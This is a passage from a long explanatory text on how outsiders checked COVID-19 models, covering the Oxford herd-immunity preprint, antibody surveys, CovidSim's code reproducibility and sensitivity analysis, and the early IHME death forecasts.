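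Lourenço and colleagues knew about the ambiguity. They wrote that the share already immune was inversely related to the share at risk (ρ), and that antibody tests could measure the first and so determine the second. They were much less careful in their abstract, where they wrote that the epidemics in the UK and Italy "have already led to the accumulation of significant levels of herd immunity". That holds in the scenarios with ρ at 1% or 0.1%, but not in the one with ρ at 10%, which fits the deaths equally well.

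### Release through the press

The team posted a draft on Dropbox two days before the preprint appeared. In a disclaimer, they wrote that the material was not final and that the code would follow as soon as possible, and they gave a public relations consultant as the press contact. The *Financial Times* headline was "Coronavirus may have infected half of UK population", although no scenario in the study had given a half. Live Science's *Has half the UK already caught COVID-19?* lists the *Evening Standard*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* among the papers that followed.

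Clark's *Spectator* article *What if half the population already has coronavirus?* asked whether the government's original policy of relying on herd immunity had been right, and attributed that inference to the Oxford team. The study did not assess any policy. The Week's *New Oxford study suggests millions of people may have already built up* reported that Gupta supported the UK's shutdown even if the study proved right.

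Ahmed (2020), in *Oxford Model Touting 'Herd Immunity' was Promoted by PR Agency*, quoted research fellow Lewis Mackenzie, who thought it irresponsible to encourage press coverage before other scientists could comment. Oxford University replied that its academics were free to make their own arrangements with the press. That is true, but a reporter who received the draft that day had no code to run or published reviews to read.

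### The criticisms

Most critics focused on ρ, the share of people at risk of severe disease. Simon Gubbins, who led a disease transmission group at the Pirbright Institute, an animal health laboratory, told the Science Media Centre that the study was good research but did not show that over half the country had caught the virus. He said ρ "cannot be estimated as part of the analysis, so it has to be assumed". James Wood, a Cambridge specialist in infection dynamics, objected that the team drew conclusions from the fit despite acknowledging how sensitive its results were.

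Other critics objected to the model's structure. Paul Hunter, a professor of medicine at the University of East Anglia, pointed out that the model treats all infected people as equally infectious and assumes that anyone in the country is equally likely to meet anyone else. Gubbins thought this mixing assumption would make the model overstate the speed of spread and therefore the share infected. Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, noted that London was well ahead of other regions, so a national average could be too low for some places and too high for others. These objections are sound, but the ambiguity would remain in a model with regions and households, because it would also need a fatality rate.

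In *Has over half of the UK already been exposed to COVID-19?*, McDonald checked the Oxford model's inputs one by one for a group of actuaries. He found most of them reasonable and well supported, but saw no justification for the range of ρ, the share of the population at risk of severe disease. He doubted that ρ could be as low as 1%, since almost half of England's over-65s had high blood pressure and nearly one in five had heart disease. However, the Oxford team had explicitly assumed that only a fraction of the recognised risk groups was in real danger, which weakens his objection. He also thought that 144 UK deaths were few for fitting a model that reached back to the start of transmission.

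The most effective criticism used only published figures and simple arithmetic. In a letter to the *Financial Times*, Tim Colbourn, an epidemiologist at University College London, and several colleagues cited figures for Lombardy, the Italian region with the worst outbreak. By 24 March, hospitals there had admitted 10,905 COVID-19 patients in a population of about 10 million, or 1.08 per thousand. If only one person in a thousand were at risk of severe disease, Lombardy would already have had more hospital patients than people who could become seriously ill. It had also recorded 4,178 deaths, but there would be only about 1,400 under the 0.1% scenario even if everyone in the region caught the virus.

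That was enough to reject the 68% scenario on the day the newspapers reported it. It did not rule out the scenarios with 1% of the population at risk, which allow about 14,000 deaths in Lombardy and still imply that more than a third of the UK had been infected.

On 25 March, Neil Ferguson told the Science and Technology Committee that his group had analysed data from Italian villages where health workers had swabbed every resident at different stages of the outbreak, and that the results were "nowhere near the Gupta scenario". He added that SAGE had already considered and ruled out similar assumptions. Ferguson was defending a rival model, but his comparison was the right one, because testing everyone reveals the mild infections that ordinary case counts miss.

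### Gupta's reply

The authors answered that people had misread the study. Paul Klenerman, an Oxford immunologist and one of the eight authors, told the news agency AFP that "it wasn't supposed to predict any particular outcome" (Galey, 2020, *British study shows unknowns of COVID-19 spread*). The study's point was that governments needed antibody surveys.

Gupta repeated this in a June interview with Ireland, *All I'm presenting is a range of possibilities*. She described the study as "just laying out the various possibilities, including the Imperial scenario", and called for tests to choose between them. She found it painful that some academics had called the work dangerous. She had also objected to what she saw as uncritical acceptance of the Imperial model.

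Her reply is mostly right about the body of the study. Setting ρ to 3% and 10% implies fatality rates of 0.42% and 1.4%, almost exactly the ends of Report 9's credible interval, so the Imperial estimate did fall within the range the study tested. But those values appeared only in a final sensitivity chart. The three UK scenarios presented in detail all had fatality rates of 0.14% or lower, and the abstract presented substantial immunity as a finding.

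Her complaint about the Imperial model was also partly justified. Ferguson's team had adjusted the number of early infections until the simulated deaths matched the recorded ones, which works for almost any fatality rate. The recorded deaths therefore could not show whether the 0.9% in Report 9 or the Oxford team's 0.14% was correct. The Imperial estimate was better supported because it came from separate data from China.

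In December 2020 Lourenço and colleagues posted a second version of the preprint, with five authors instead of eight. According to a note, some authors had withdrawn their names because the results had been partly misinterpreted.

### What the antibody surveys found

Antibody tests on a sample of people measure z without an epidemic model. The first British result came from Scotland, and six of the eight Oxford authors, including Gupta, helped produce it. *Neutralising antibodies to SARS coronavirus 2 in Scottish blood donors*, by Thompson, Grayson and colleagues, reported no antibodies in 500 samples from 17 March, and antibodies in six of another 500 (1.2%) from 21 to 23 March.

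The 1.2% and 68% figures are not directly comparable, because people take two to three weeks to develop antibodies and the second batch therefore mainly reflects infections from the first days of March. In the Oxford model, 144 deaths by 19 March and a ρ of 0.1% imply that only about 1.5% of the UK had caught the virus by 2 March. The Scottish result was therefore compatible with even the most extreme scenario. Thompson and colleagues warned that the rise between the two batches could not show the current level of infection, and that donor centres turned away people with recent respiratory symptoms, which would lower the count.

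The later samples were more informative. If the 68% scenario had been right, the share of positive donors should have risen sharply in April, as people infected by mid-March developed antibodies. *Detection of neutralising antibodies to SARS-CoV-2*, which followed the Scottish donors until 18 May, found no significant rise after 5 to 6 April. Infections clustered in certain postcodes, with hardly any in other areas.

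In England, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced on 21 May that about 17% of Londoners and 5% of people elsewhere in the country had antibodies (Horti, 2020, *Around 17 per cent of Londoners*). A week later, the Office for National Statistics estimated 6.8% for England, with a range of 5.2% to 8.6%. Public Health England's *Sero epidemiology Report Summary 12* put the figure for blood donors at 7.2% in early summer. In the largest survey, more than 100,000 people tested themselves at home. That survey, reported in August, found that about 6% of people in England, or 3.4 million, had caught the virus, and that the rate in London was twice as high (Ross, 2020, *Millions in England test positive for COVID-19 antibodies*).

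These percentages also include people who caught the virus after 19 March, so the share infected by that date was lower still. Even London's 17% is less than half of the 36% that the Oxford team gave for the whole country.

Gupta was not convinced in June. She mentioned a paper suggesting that only 20% of infected people make antibodies. If so, finding antibodies in 7% of people would mean that 35% had been infected, almost exactly the Oxford team's lower estimate. Public Health England had corrected its figure for test errors. Its test detected 132 of 160 known infections (82.5%) and correctly cleared 569 of 574 uninfected samples (99.1%). With those error rates, a true prevalence of 7.2% would produce about 6.8% positive samples, so the correction is small. It would be too small if the 160 known infections were mostly severe and mild ones left fewer antibodies. But Gupta also cited a report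 that 60% of people in Bergamo, in Lombardy, had antibodies, and no representative sample could exceed 20% if only a fifth of infected people made them.

The surveys also made it possible to estimate the missing fatality rate. England had about 48,000 COVID-19 deaths in the first wave, which is 1.4% of 3.4 million infections. This rate is probably too high, since many deaths occurred in care homes, whose residents a home-testing survey would largely miss. Even half that rate would be five times the 0.14% in the Oxford team's middle scenario and fifty times the 0.014% in its most extreme one. England's deaths alone were also five times the maximum of 9,400 for the entire UK under the extreme scenario.

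Ferguson's forecast of infections was also too low, but by much less. In March he had told MPs that up to 5% of Londoners, or at the very most 10%, might catch the virus over the next six months.

High estimates of past infection kept appearing, and in mid-May several newspapers reported that 19 million people in the UK had probably had the virus. That was about 28% of the population, four times what the surveys were finding. Full Fact's *It is not clear that 19 million people have already had* (2020) called the estimate highly uncertain and noted that other scientists had challenged it.

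Antibody surveys measure how many people have had the virus, but not how many could still catch it. *The impact of host resistance on cumulative mortality*, from Gupta's group (Lourenço, Pinotti and colleagues), explored the possibility that earlier immune responses made some people resistant from the start. If enough people were resistant, a country could be close to herd immunity even if few people had antibodies. The second wave in the winter of 2020 was strong evidence against that idea for the UK.

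### How an outsider can find such an assumption

A reader can start without specialist software by listing a model's inputs and checking what measurement, if any, fixes each one. The Oxford study made this fairly easy because its list of inputs had a column for supporting studies. The only biological input with no study listed was ρ.

| Input | Where the Oxford team's value came from | Measurement that would fix it |
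|---|---|---|
| R0 | Earlier studies | Growth rate of the epidemic, together with the infectious period |
| Infectious period | Earlier studies | Repeated tests on infected people; tracing of who infected whom |
| Days from infection to death | An earlier study | Dates of exposure, symptoms and death in individual patients |
| Chance of dying from severe disease | Earlier studies | Outcomes of severely ill patients |
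| Share at risk of severe disease | Assumed | Hospital admissions or deaths, divided by infections from an antibody survey |
| Start of transmission | The fit to deaths | Virus genomes, whose accumulated mutations indicate how long the virus has been spreading |
| Equal mixing of the population | Built into the equations | Surveys of people's contacts; infection counts by region |

Mark Woolhouse proposed the genome test at the time, because the 68% scenario required the epidemic to have started earlier. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* recommends antibody surveys to measure the number of undetected infections directly. A reference supports a model input only if it reports a measurement of the same thing in a similar population.

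A reader can then recompute the headline result by hand. For a model fitted to deaths, this means dividing the deaths by the infection fatality rate to get past infections, then doubling that number as many times as the growth rate allows between infection and death. In the Oxford team's 0.1% scenario, 144 deaths divided by a fatality rate of 0.014% gives about a million people infected by 2 March. Seventeen days of growth at the model's pace is nearly seven doublings, more than enough for infections to reach the size of the population. With a fatality rate of 1.4%, the same calculation gives about 10,000 people infected by that date. If changing one input tenfold or a hundredfold transforms the headline result but leaves the fit to past data intact, the result depends on that input and the data do not support the result.

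For the Lombardy check, a reader can then multiply the population by the fatality rate to find the most deaths the scenario permits, and compare this with deaths in the place where the epidemic is furthest advanced.

It also helps to test a model slightly beyond its data and see whether the result still makes sense. The Open University's *Making decisions based on flawed statistics* did this with a study that had extended a trend between reported cases and infection rates in local authorities. Just past the end of the trend line, at 7 reported cases per 1,000 people, the predicted infection rate is negative, which is meaningless.

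Hand checks like these work well for a model with three equations. In a simulation as large as CovidSim, many inputs interact, so finding the important ones requires running the program many times with different values.

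## Re-running a model and varying its inputs

CovidSim has 940 inputs and simulates a person for every resident of Great Britain, so outsiders need its code to check it. They can test its reproducibility by running it on the published inputs and comparing the output with the published results. They can also do a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and measuring how much the results change. In March 2020 nobody outside Imperial College could do either, because the college had published Report 9 without the code.

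### How the code became public

On 22 March 2020, six days after Report 9, Neil Ferguson tweeted that he had written the code, thousands of lines of undocumented C, more than 13 years earlier to model influenza pandemics. Chue Hong and Hettrick (2020) partly defend him in *Critique software, but understand the constraints it's written under*, arguing that universities judge researchers on their publications, so researchers gain little by tidying code for others to read. That explains why the code was unfit to share, but outsiders could still have done more with untidy code than with none.

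Ferguson's team then reworked the code with help from Microsoft, the code-hosting company GitHub, the video game programmer John Carmack and a Royal Society scheme that recruited scientists from other fields to pandemic modelling. In late April the team posted the result on GitHub under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. The developers warned that the documentation was "currently sparse" because everyone was working on the COVID-19 response.

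This reworked code was meant to implement the same model as the original code that produced Report 9, but it was a different program. Many later arguments about whether someone had "checked the Imperial model" depended on which of the two programs they had run.

### The software engineers' objections

The best-known attack on the code came from a pseudonymous programmer, "Sue Denim", on Lockdown Sceptics, a website opposed to the restrictions. Denim called for the retraction of every paper based on the code and suggested defunding academic epidemiology altogether, in conclusions reprinted in Fuller Treacy Money's *Email of the day on the need for lockdowns*. On 11 May the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne told the House of Commons that the code had received "very significant peer criticism". Another Conservative, David Davis, complained of "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

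Michael Wooldridge, head of computer science at Oxford, reviewed the complaints in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The code had few comments, and the original was reportedly a single file of about 15,000 lines. C was an odd choice for simulating people. Some assumptions were written into the code, so a reader would have to reconstruct them. Wooldridge regards most of this as superficial, because it concerns how a program looks rather than what it does. The hidden assumptions are more serious, because readers cannot check what measurement supports an input that is not listed.

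The reviewers also complained, fairly, that the code had no automated tests, which are small programs that give part of the code a problem with a known answer. Such tests are the usual way to verify a model, meaning to check that it matches its specification. The developers supplied some tests with the reworked code, but these used made-up data and could not show whether the original code had been correct in March.

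The most damaging criticism of CovidSim was that it gave different results from the same inputs. A computer calculates a simulation's random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so running the simulation again with the same seed should produce the same epidemic. CovidSim sometimes produced a different one, for two unrelated reasons.

One reason two runs can differ is that the program divides its work among several threads to run faster. Threads are streams of calculation that run side by side, and they do not always finish in the same order. If the program assigns simulated people to schools and workplaces in that order, two runs with the same seed start from slightly different populations. The reworked code's developers promise identical results only if users keep the seeds and the number of threads the same.

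The other was a bug. The program takes a long time to build its network of households, schools and workplaces, so it can save the network and reload it later. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh reported on GitHub that a run with the saved network differed from one that built it afresh, and that the results were "quite different", according to a newspaper report copied into the forum thread *Corona virus* (2020). A commenter on the blog post *Quiz* (2020) traced the difference to the seed, which the program set twice in one case and once in the other. The commenter thought the rework had introduced the fault and the developers had corrected it within two days. The comment is weak evidence that the rework introduced the fault, because Imperial's instructions for the original code also mention a saved network file.

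Whichever program had the bug, it replaced one set of random draws with another, as a different seed would. Graeme Ackland, the computer simulation specialist who led the Edinburgh group, later called it "an irrelevant bug" on the University of Edinburgh's *COVID-19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis* page. His group had found that total deaths varied by about 5% between runs, and the date of the peak by about five days. If infections double every three days, a five-day shift makes one run's daily deaths more than three times the other's on the same date during the growth phase. Two runs can therefore look very different on a chart even when their total deaths are almost the same.

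A better objection was that Report 9 used a single run for each result instead of averaging many. Noise of 5% is much smaller than the uncertainty in the fatality rate, but it can matter when comparing two policies whose projected death tolls differ by only a few per cent.

Imperial's defence appeared in the Sunday Telegraph, which ran *Imperial's programming could go down as the most devastating software mistake* (2020). The college replied that epidemiology "is not a branch of computer science" and that the case for lockdown rested on the scientific consensus that the virus spread easily and killed more than 0.5% of the people it infected. This supports the figure of 510,000 deaths well, since multiplying three numbers gives nearly the same result, but it is a poor defence of the model's comparisons between policies, such as whether to add school closures to household quarantine. Those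 comparisons can't be worked out by hand, and they were the reason for building a simulation.

Several software specialists took a milder view than the newspapers. Carmack wrote that the code did better in automated analysis than much modern code, and that most of the bugs were in parts of the program that the runs did not use. Bill Mitchell of the British Computer Society told Times Higher Education that there was "no credible evidence" of major problems, although he thought the affair showed weaknesses in how academics write and review software. Wooldridge concluded that the code was "not pretty" but that this did not make it wrong.

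Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, applied a stricter test. They think that developers of influential epidemic simulators should meet the standards for safety-critical software, like that in cars and aircraft, and found that the public CovidSim archive fell short. They deliberately did not assess the epidemiology. The comparison with aircraft is limited because a flight computer acts on its own output within a fraction of a second, whereas CovidSim's results reached ministers through a committee of scientists, alongside those of other models. Even so, it is hard to justify having no tests for a program used in deciding whether to close a country's schools.

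### What CODECHECK ran

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, co-founded a project called Codecheck in 2019. Researchers give it their code and data, and a checker independently runs the code to see whether it reproduces their results. He issued CODECHECK (2020), a certificate for Report 9, on 29 May.

Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* describes how Eglen ran the reworked code on a high-performance computer in his faculty, with help from a colleague, Kacper Kornet. Ferguson supplied two scripts that condensed the output into summary files. Eglen's summary files were identical to the ones Ferguson had produced from the same program, and they gave the same tables when pasted into Ferguson's spreadsheet.

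Eglen then compared those numbers with the ones printed in Report 9. Most differed by less than 5%. He gave three reasons for the differences: the reworked code no longer varied from run to run in the way the original had, the population files were slightly different, and the new figures averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one. The Edinburgh group found a gap of about the same size between two runs of the same program with different random numbers.

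The identical files show that the reworked code does not depend on anything peculiar to Imperial's computers or on a step that Ferguson did by hand and forgot to mention. They cannot reveal errors in the code, because a program with a mistake in it makes the same mistake on any computer. The University of Cambridge stated that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology. Imperial overstated the result in October, when it wrote in *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* that the check had confirmed the "reproducibility and quality" of the code. Eglen had confirmed only its reproducibility, since comparing output files does not measure quality.

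### The original code

On 9 July 2020 Imperial released the original code in response to a freedom of information request, after an internal review of how it had handled the request. The release attracted little notice. A reader described it three months later in a letter published with The BMJ's *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020), which reported the Edinburgh group's own re-runs. According to Imperial's instructions, quoted in the letter, a user first needed a licence for LandScan 2018, a commercial dataset of where people live. The code would then reproduce Report 9 exactly only on a Windows machine with 32 processor cores, using the network file that Imperial provided.

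A team of computational scientists exactly reproduced the numbers in Report 9 by running the original code on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. They could not reproduce them on a Linux computer, and did not investigate why because Imperial no longer supported that version. The same team later used a software package called EasyVVUQ to make the most thorough study of CovidSim's inputs.

The exact match shows that the original code produced the printed tables. Eglen's CODECHECK certificate could not show this because he had not run that code. The match also makes it very unlikely that anyone had mistyped the results or adjusted them by hand. The dependence on one kind of machine is a drawback, but it is to be expected from the developers' account of threads.

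The letter writer also complained that the Edinburgh paper said Imperial had not released the original code, although by October anyone could have asked for it. Ackland had replied by email that his colleagues saw no point in using the original when they had a better version. In their published answer, the Edinburgh team accepted that they could have obtained it but maintained that none of their conclusions would have changed. Given the exact match on Azure and the small differences in Cambridge, that is probably right for the scenarios in Report 9. But as another letter pointed out, a rewritten program can still behave differently from the original in situations that no one has compared.

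### The Edinburgh re-runs

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) were specialists in astrophysics, particle physics and computer simulation who had joined the Royal Society scheme. They kept the inputs from March because they wanted to find out what ministers could have learned from the model at that time. They ran the reworked code ten times for each scenario, over 800 simulated days beginning on 1 January 2020, and counted deaths in every wave, not only the first.

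Their tables closely matched those in Report 9, and Imperial called this "further independent confirmation". The group had no part in writing Report 9, but one of its members, Victoria Martin, had supervised testing of the reworked code before its release, and Ferguson had given advice and shared data. Ackland recalls that others judged the work "not independent" for that reason.

The group then compared the model with the deaths that had occurred in the meantime. It simulated school closures, home isolation, household quarantine and general distancing from 23 March, and adjusted the size of the early epidemic to give about 15,600 deaths by 9 April. An R0 between 3.0 and 3.5 fitted the recorded deaths best, whereas Report 9 had used values no higher than 2.6. In the abstract, Rice and colleagues wrote that with an R0 of about 3.5 the model "would have produced a good forecast of the subsequent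 data".

The group chose the R0 after seeing the deaths. It also used deaths up to 9 April to set the starting point, while Ferguson's team had only those up to 14 March. The result shows that CovidSim can reproduce the first wave with a believable R0, but not that anyone could have picked that value on 16 March, when SAGE still thought cases were doubling every five or six days. Rice and colleagues make the same point and say the missing information was not a failure of the model.

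Rice and colleagues also acknowledge that changes to other inputs could have fitted the deaths just as well. This is the problem of identifiability again, and the antibody surveys show that it mattered. In the best-fitting runs, about 10% of people caught the virus in the first wave, whereas the surveys found 5% to 7%. The runs got the number of deaths about right but had too many infections. They thought that outbreaks in care homes, where an infection was much more likely to kill, might account for some of the difference.

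The higher R0 would have changed the advice on timing more than it would have changed the projected death toll. In the SIR equations, raising R0 from 2.4 to 3.5 increases the share of people who eventually catch the virus from 88% to 97%, but with the same infectious period it makes the early epidemic grow 1.8 times as fast, so hospitals would have had less time to prepare than Report 9 implied.

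Newspapers reported the finding that adding school closures to home isolation, household quarantine and distancing for the over-70s reduced peak demand for intensive care during the measures but increased the total number of deaths. The figures were already in Report 9's tables, though few people had noticed them. Rice and colleagues found the reason by splitting the simulated cases by age. Without closures, there was one wave, mostly among younger people, and it was largely over by the time the over-70s stopped distancing. With closures, the first wave was small and left many people susceptible. When schools reopened, cases rose again among the young, and the virus was still circulating widely when older people resumed their normal contacts.

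To test the objection that children sent home would infect their relatives instead, the group raised the infection rate at home to an extremely high level, which made little difference to the results.

The result depends on the measures ending after about three months and never returning, and on there being no vaccine. Richard James, a retired GP, wrote to The BMJ that the paper did not make this clear enough and that readers could easily think its conclusion applied to the autumn of 2020. Another correspondent quoted a *Daily Mail* headline that COVID-19 rules might increase deaths. The authors replied that they had told every interviewer they were not advocating a policy, but that this never appeared in print. Like the figure of 510,000 deaths, the result was repeated without the conditions it depended on.

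Ackland had asked in an accompanying article why the government had ignored the advice about schools, but Roland Salmon pointed out in his letter that Report 9 had recommended closing schools and universities as part of suppression. Using essentially the same code and data, one team had concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy, while the other had stressed protecting vulnerable people. Rerunning the code could not settle their disagreement, which was over how to weigh overflowing hospitals in April against deaths in the winter.

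Rice and colleagues also found a mismatch between Report 9 and one of its input files. The report describes its closure measure as covering both schools and universities, but universities stayed open in the file for the scenario with isolation, quarantine and distancing for the over-70s. The paper mentions this only in passing. Nobody could have found the mismatch without the files, and CODECHECK could not have caught it, because re-running the same file leaves the universities open as well.

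### How to measure what drives a result

Re-running a model with one changed input, as the Edinburgh group did with R0, shows whether that input matters. To rank many inputs, modellers give each a range of plausible values, run the model with many combinations, and estimate how much of the variation in the output each input causes. The usual measure is the Sobol index, which uses variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean.

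Suppose deaths equal infections multiplied by the fatality rate. Infections are either 20 million or 40 million, the fatality rate is either 0.4% or 1.2%, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| Deaths | Fatality rate 0.4% | Fatality rate 1.2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million infected | 80,000 | 240,000 | 160,000 |
| 40 million infected | 160,000 | 480,000 | 320,000 |
| Average | 120,000 | 360,000 | 240,000 |

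The four results differ from the overall average by 160,000, 0, 80,000 and 240,000 deaths. In units of a thousand deaths, the average of the squared differences is 22,400, which is the total variance V. Averaging each column smooths out the effect of infections and isolates the effect of the fatality rate. The two column averages, 120,000 and 360,000, each differ from the overall average by 120,000, so their variance is 14,400. The row averages give a variance of 6,400 for infections in the same way.

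The first-order Sobol index of an input is its own variance divided by the total:

S = V(input) / V

The fatality rate alone accounts for 64% of the variance in predicted deaths (an index of 14,400 / 22,400), and infections alone account for 29%. The remaining 7% comes from the interaction between the two, since an increase in infections causes more deaths when the fatality rate is also high. A modeller with money for only one study should use it to measure the fatality rate.

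A second measure compares the spread of a model's output with the spread of its inputs. It uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the mean. In the example, the coefficient is 0.33 for infections and 0.50 for the fatality rate, an average of 0.42. For deaths it is 0.62. The ratio of 0.62 to 0.42 is about 1.5, so the model amplifies the uncertainty in its inputs by about half. A ratio below one would mean that the model reduced the uncertainty.

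Epidemic models tend to greatly amplify changes in their inputs because growth compounds. Lengthening a doubling time of three days by 10% nearly halves the number of infections after 30 days.

### Varying nineteen of CovidSim's inputs

The EasyVVUQ team applied both measures to the reworked code in 2021. Its count of 940 inputs includes every entry in the input files. Many of these, such as the vaccination settings, do nothing in a COVID-19 run. With advice from Imperial, the team picked 60 for closer study and grouped them by whether they concerned the government's measures, the disease or the geography of contacts.

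Testing every combination of 60 inputs is impossible, because even two values for each would require more than a billion billion runs. The team instead used an adaptive method that starts with every input at a central value and tries a few other values for each. It then adds runs only for the inputs where the output changes in ways the earlier runs did not predict. In trial rounds on the 60 inputs, this method singled out 19 at least once, and the team kept those. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

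The team then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios on the Eagle supercomputer in Poznań, Poland. Both were based on Report 9's strongest suppression policy, which included on-and-off school closures and general distancing. The second used the settings that had produced the most deaths in Report 9.

| | Strict scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly intensive care cases that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
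| Where Report 9's figure fell | About the lower edge of the 68% interval | About the lower edge of the 68% interval |
| Variance due to the three main inputs | About 50% | About 67% |
| Variance due to all 19 inputs acting singly | Just under 80% | About 90% |
| Output variation divided by input variation | 3 | 2 |
| Match with recorded UK deaths | Far too low | Too low, but closer |

For the strict scenario, Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths over two years. The reworked code, averaged over several runs, gives 9,500. When the team varied the 19 inputs, the average was almost twice as high, and the distribution had a long tail reaching five or six times Report 9's figure. About 16% of the distribution lay below the published number, so according to the model, the true toll had about a five-in-six chance of exceeding it. Part of the reason is that growth compounds, so slightly faster growth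 adds more deaths than slightly slower growth removes.

Report 9 never said that deaths in the coming months would match its figure of 8,700. But a minister who saw that figure beside 510,000 had no way to know that the same model, with inputs nobody could rule out, might have put the lower figure near 50,000.

The spread affects dates as well as totals. In the looser scenario, a single run reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With other reasonable inputs and the same policy, the model reaches that number in under 200 days. The uncertainty about dates matters more to a health service planning when it will need beds.

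Three inputs affected the results most. The latent period, the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, had the largest effect in the first weeks, when it sets how fast the epidemic grows. After that, the results depended mainly on how much distancing reduced people's contacts and how long people with symptoms waited before isolating. The geographical inputs, which account for much of the model's detail, had comparatively little effect on national deaths.

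Two of the three inputs describe how people respond to government measures. Laboratory work could not have measured them in mid-March 2020, because Britain had not yet imposed the measures. This supports SPI-M-O's statement to the government on 20 March that it could not meaningfully model the effect of going further. It also suggests that the quickest way to improve these inputs would have been to survey people's contacts during the first days of restrictions.

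The ratio of three for the strict scenario means that a typical uncertainty of 20% in the inputs becomes roughly 60% in the projected deaths. It is not a margin of error on Report 9, and it doesn't show whether the inputs were right. The team chose the input ranges partly by judgement, and acknowledged that a limit of 20% on one input might as well have been 15%. Dividing by the variation in the inputs reduces the effect of such choices on the ratio but doesn't eliminate it.

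Even with 19 inputs varying, neither distribution captured the recorded deaths well. By 1 July, England alone had more than five times the 8,700 deaths projected for two years under the strict scenario. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, so the team, like the Edinburgh group, concluded that the real epidemic had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Estimating the thresholds from the data did not fix the mismatch on its own.

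The most likely cause of the mismatch with recorded deaths is R0, which was not among the 19 inputs varied. The team treated it as part of the scenario and held it at 2.4 or 2.6, although Rice and colleagues had found that 3.0 to 3.5 fitted best. A distribution of outcomes reflects only the inputs that were varied, so these intervals leave out uncertainty about the most influential number in epidemic modelling and are too narrow to be prediction intervals. They also assume a policy that Britain did not follow exactly, with measures that switch on and off by formula, so the mismatch combines errors in the model with differences between the scenario and events.

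### What the program leaves out

A successful re-run is evidence that the published numbers came from the published method. Anyone can reproduce the Oxford team's figure of 68% from its equations, but the antibody surveys showed that the figure was wrong. Validation, which means checking that a model is fit for its purpose, needs evidence from outside the program.

Sensitivity analysis is more informative than re-running a model, because it can show that a result depends on a number nobody has measured. But it varies only the model's inputs, not its rules, so it can miss what the model leaves out. A reader named Jackson pointed out to The BMJ that CovidSim had no care homes or prisons in March 2020. According to him, Imperial's modellers had noted in a 2006 influenza paper that they lacked data on such institutions, yet Report 9 did not mention the gap, even though it recognised how much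 deadlier the virus was for old people.

Imperial's model did not originally include care homes, and changing the 19 inputs, or all 940, could not add them. Raising the fatality rate for people over 80 would have produced more deaths in that age group, but spread across the country's households instead of concentrated in buildings where one infected member of staff could start an outbreak among dozens of frail residents. A modeller could have tuned the rate until total deaths matched, and the model still would not have shown that care homes needed protective equipment. Imperial later added care homes to the model.

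A missing process is not always easy to distinguish from a wrong value. Another correspondent objected that CovidSim could not represent contact tracing. Rice and colleagues answered that tracing works only by getting people to isolate, so the model can account for it through the effectiveness of isolation. That is reasonable for estimating how much a given level of tracing would reduce infections, but it does not help estimate how many tracers a country would need or what happens when there are more cases than they can handle.

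One way to test a model's structure is to build a second model on different principles. *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models* (2021) describes an attempt to do this for the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's compartmental model, which had influenced lockdown policy. The researchers wrote a simulation of individual people, using as far as possible only what the School had published about its model. If the two models agree about policy, the advice is less likely to come from a programming bug or the choice of method. If they disagree, either the published description is not detailed enough to rely on or one of the models is wrong. The researchers judged their attempt a success.

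Having a second team write its own program from the model's description checks much more than running the same code again, and it works even when the code is private. But the second team normally takes its inputs from the first. If both programs use a fatality rate that is ten times too low, their results will agree and both will be wrong.

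## Checking forecasts against what happened

Anyone can compare a forecast with the outcome, which can reveal errors that two programs share. The comparison requires only the published numbers, their release date and a later count of the same quantity, not access to the program. The IHME model is a good example because its developers published daily death forecasts for every US state, with 95% intervals, and revised them publicly for months.

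### The curve behind the first forecast

IHME first built the model to help the University of Washington's own hospitals plan for patients. The team fitted deaths instead of cases, because so few Americans could get a test in March 2020 that case counts were unreliable. It assumed that total deaths per head in each place would follow an S-shaped curve:

D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

Here D(t) is deaths per head up to day t, p is the final total, β is the day on which daily deaths peak, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. The Gaussian error function, erf, rises from −1 to 1 in the shape of a bell curve's running total, so daily deaths follow a bell curve.

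On the peak day erf is zero and D equals p/2, so half of all deaths are still to come. For a state with 1,000 deaths by its peak, the equation predicts a total of 2,000, and if deaths took a month to climb, it predicts they will take a month to disappear. The equation has no term for the number of people still susceptible, and it cannot produce a second wave.

Early deaths show only the start of the curve, and many different bell curves start in nearly the same way. The team therefore used data from places where the outbreak was further along, though in late March only Wuhan had a complete curve. For each place, the team counted the days between deaths passing 0.31 per million and the start of distancing, which it defined by four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home, and restricting travel. A day with one measure counted as 0.67 of a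 day's delay, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. The team used Wuhan's data to set how much each day of delay raised or postponed the peak.

The team assumed that states that had not yet adopted all the measures would do so within a week, and that every state would keep them until the epidemic was over.

### The projection and the White House

IHME released the model on 26 March 2020, according to Quartz. It projected 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106. Daily deaths would exceed 2,300 in the second week of April and fall below ten nationwide, IHME's definition of the end of the epidemic, between 31 May and 6 June. At the peak, hospitals would be short of 64,175 beds, with an interval of 7,977 to 251,059. The top of that range is more than 30 times the bottom, so the projection gave little guidance on how many beds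 to add.

Five days later the White House presented its own projection of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths. Michigan Public (2020) reported that it drew in particular on the model of Chris Murray, IHME's director. Even so, the bottom of the White House range was higher than IHME's central estimate. Deborah Birx said the officials had started from Italy's experience and then looked at all the models. She also cautioned that the IHME figures relied heavily on data from New York, New Jersey and Connecticut.

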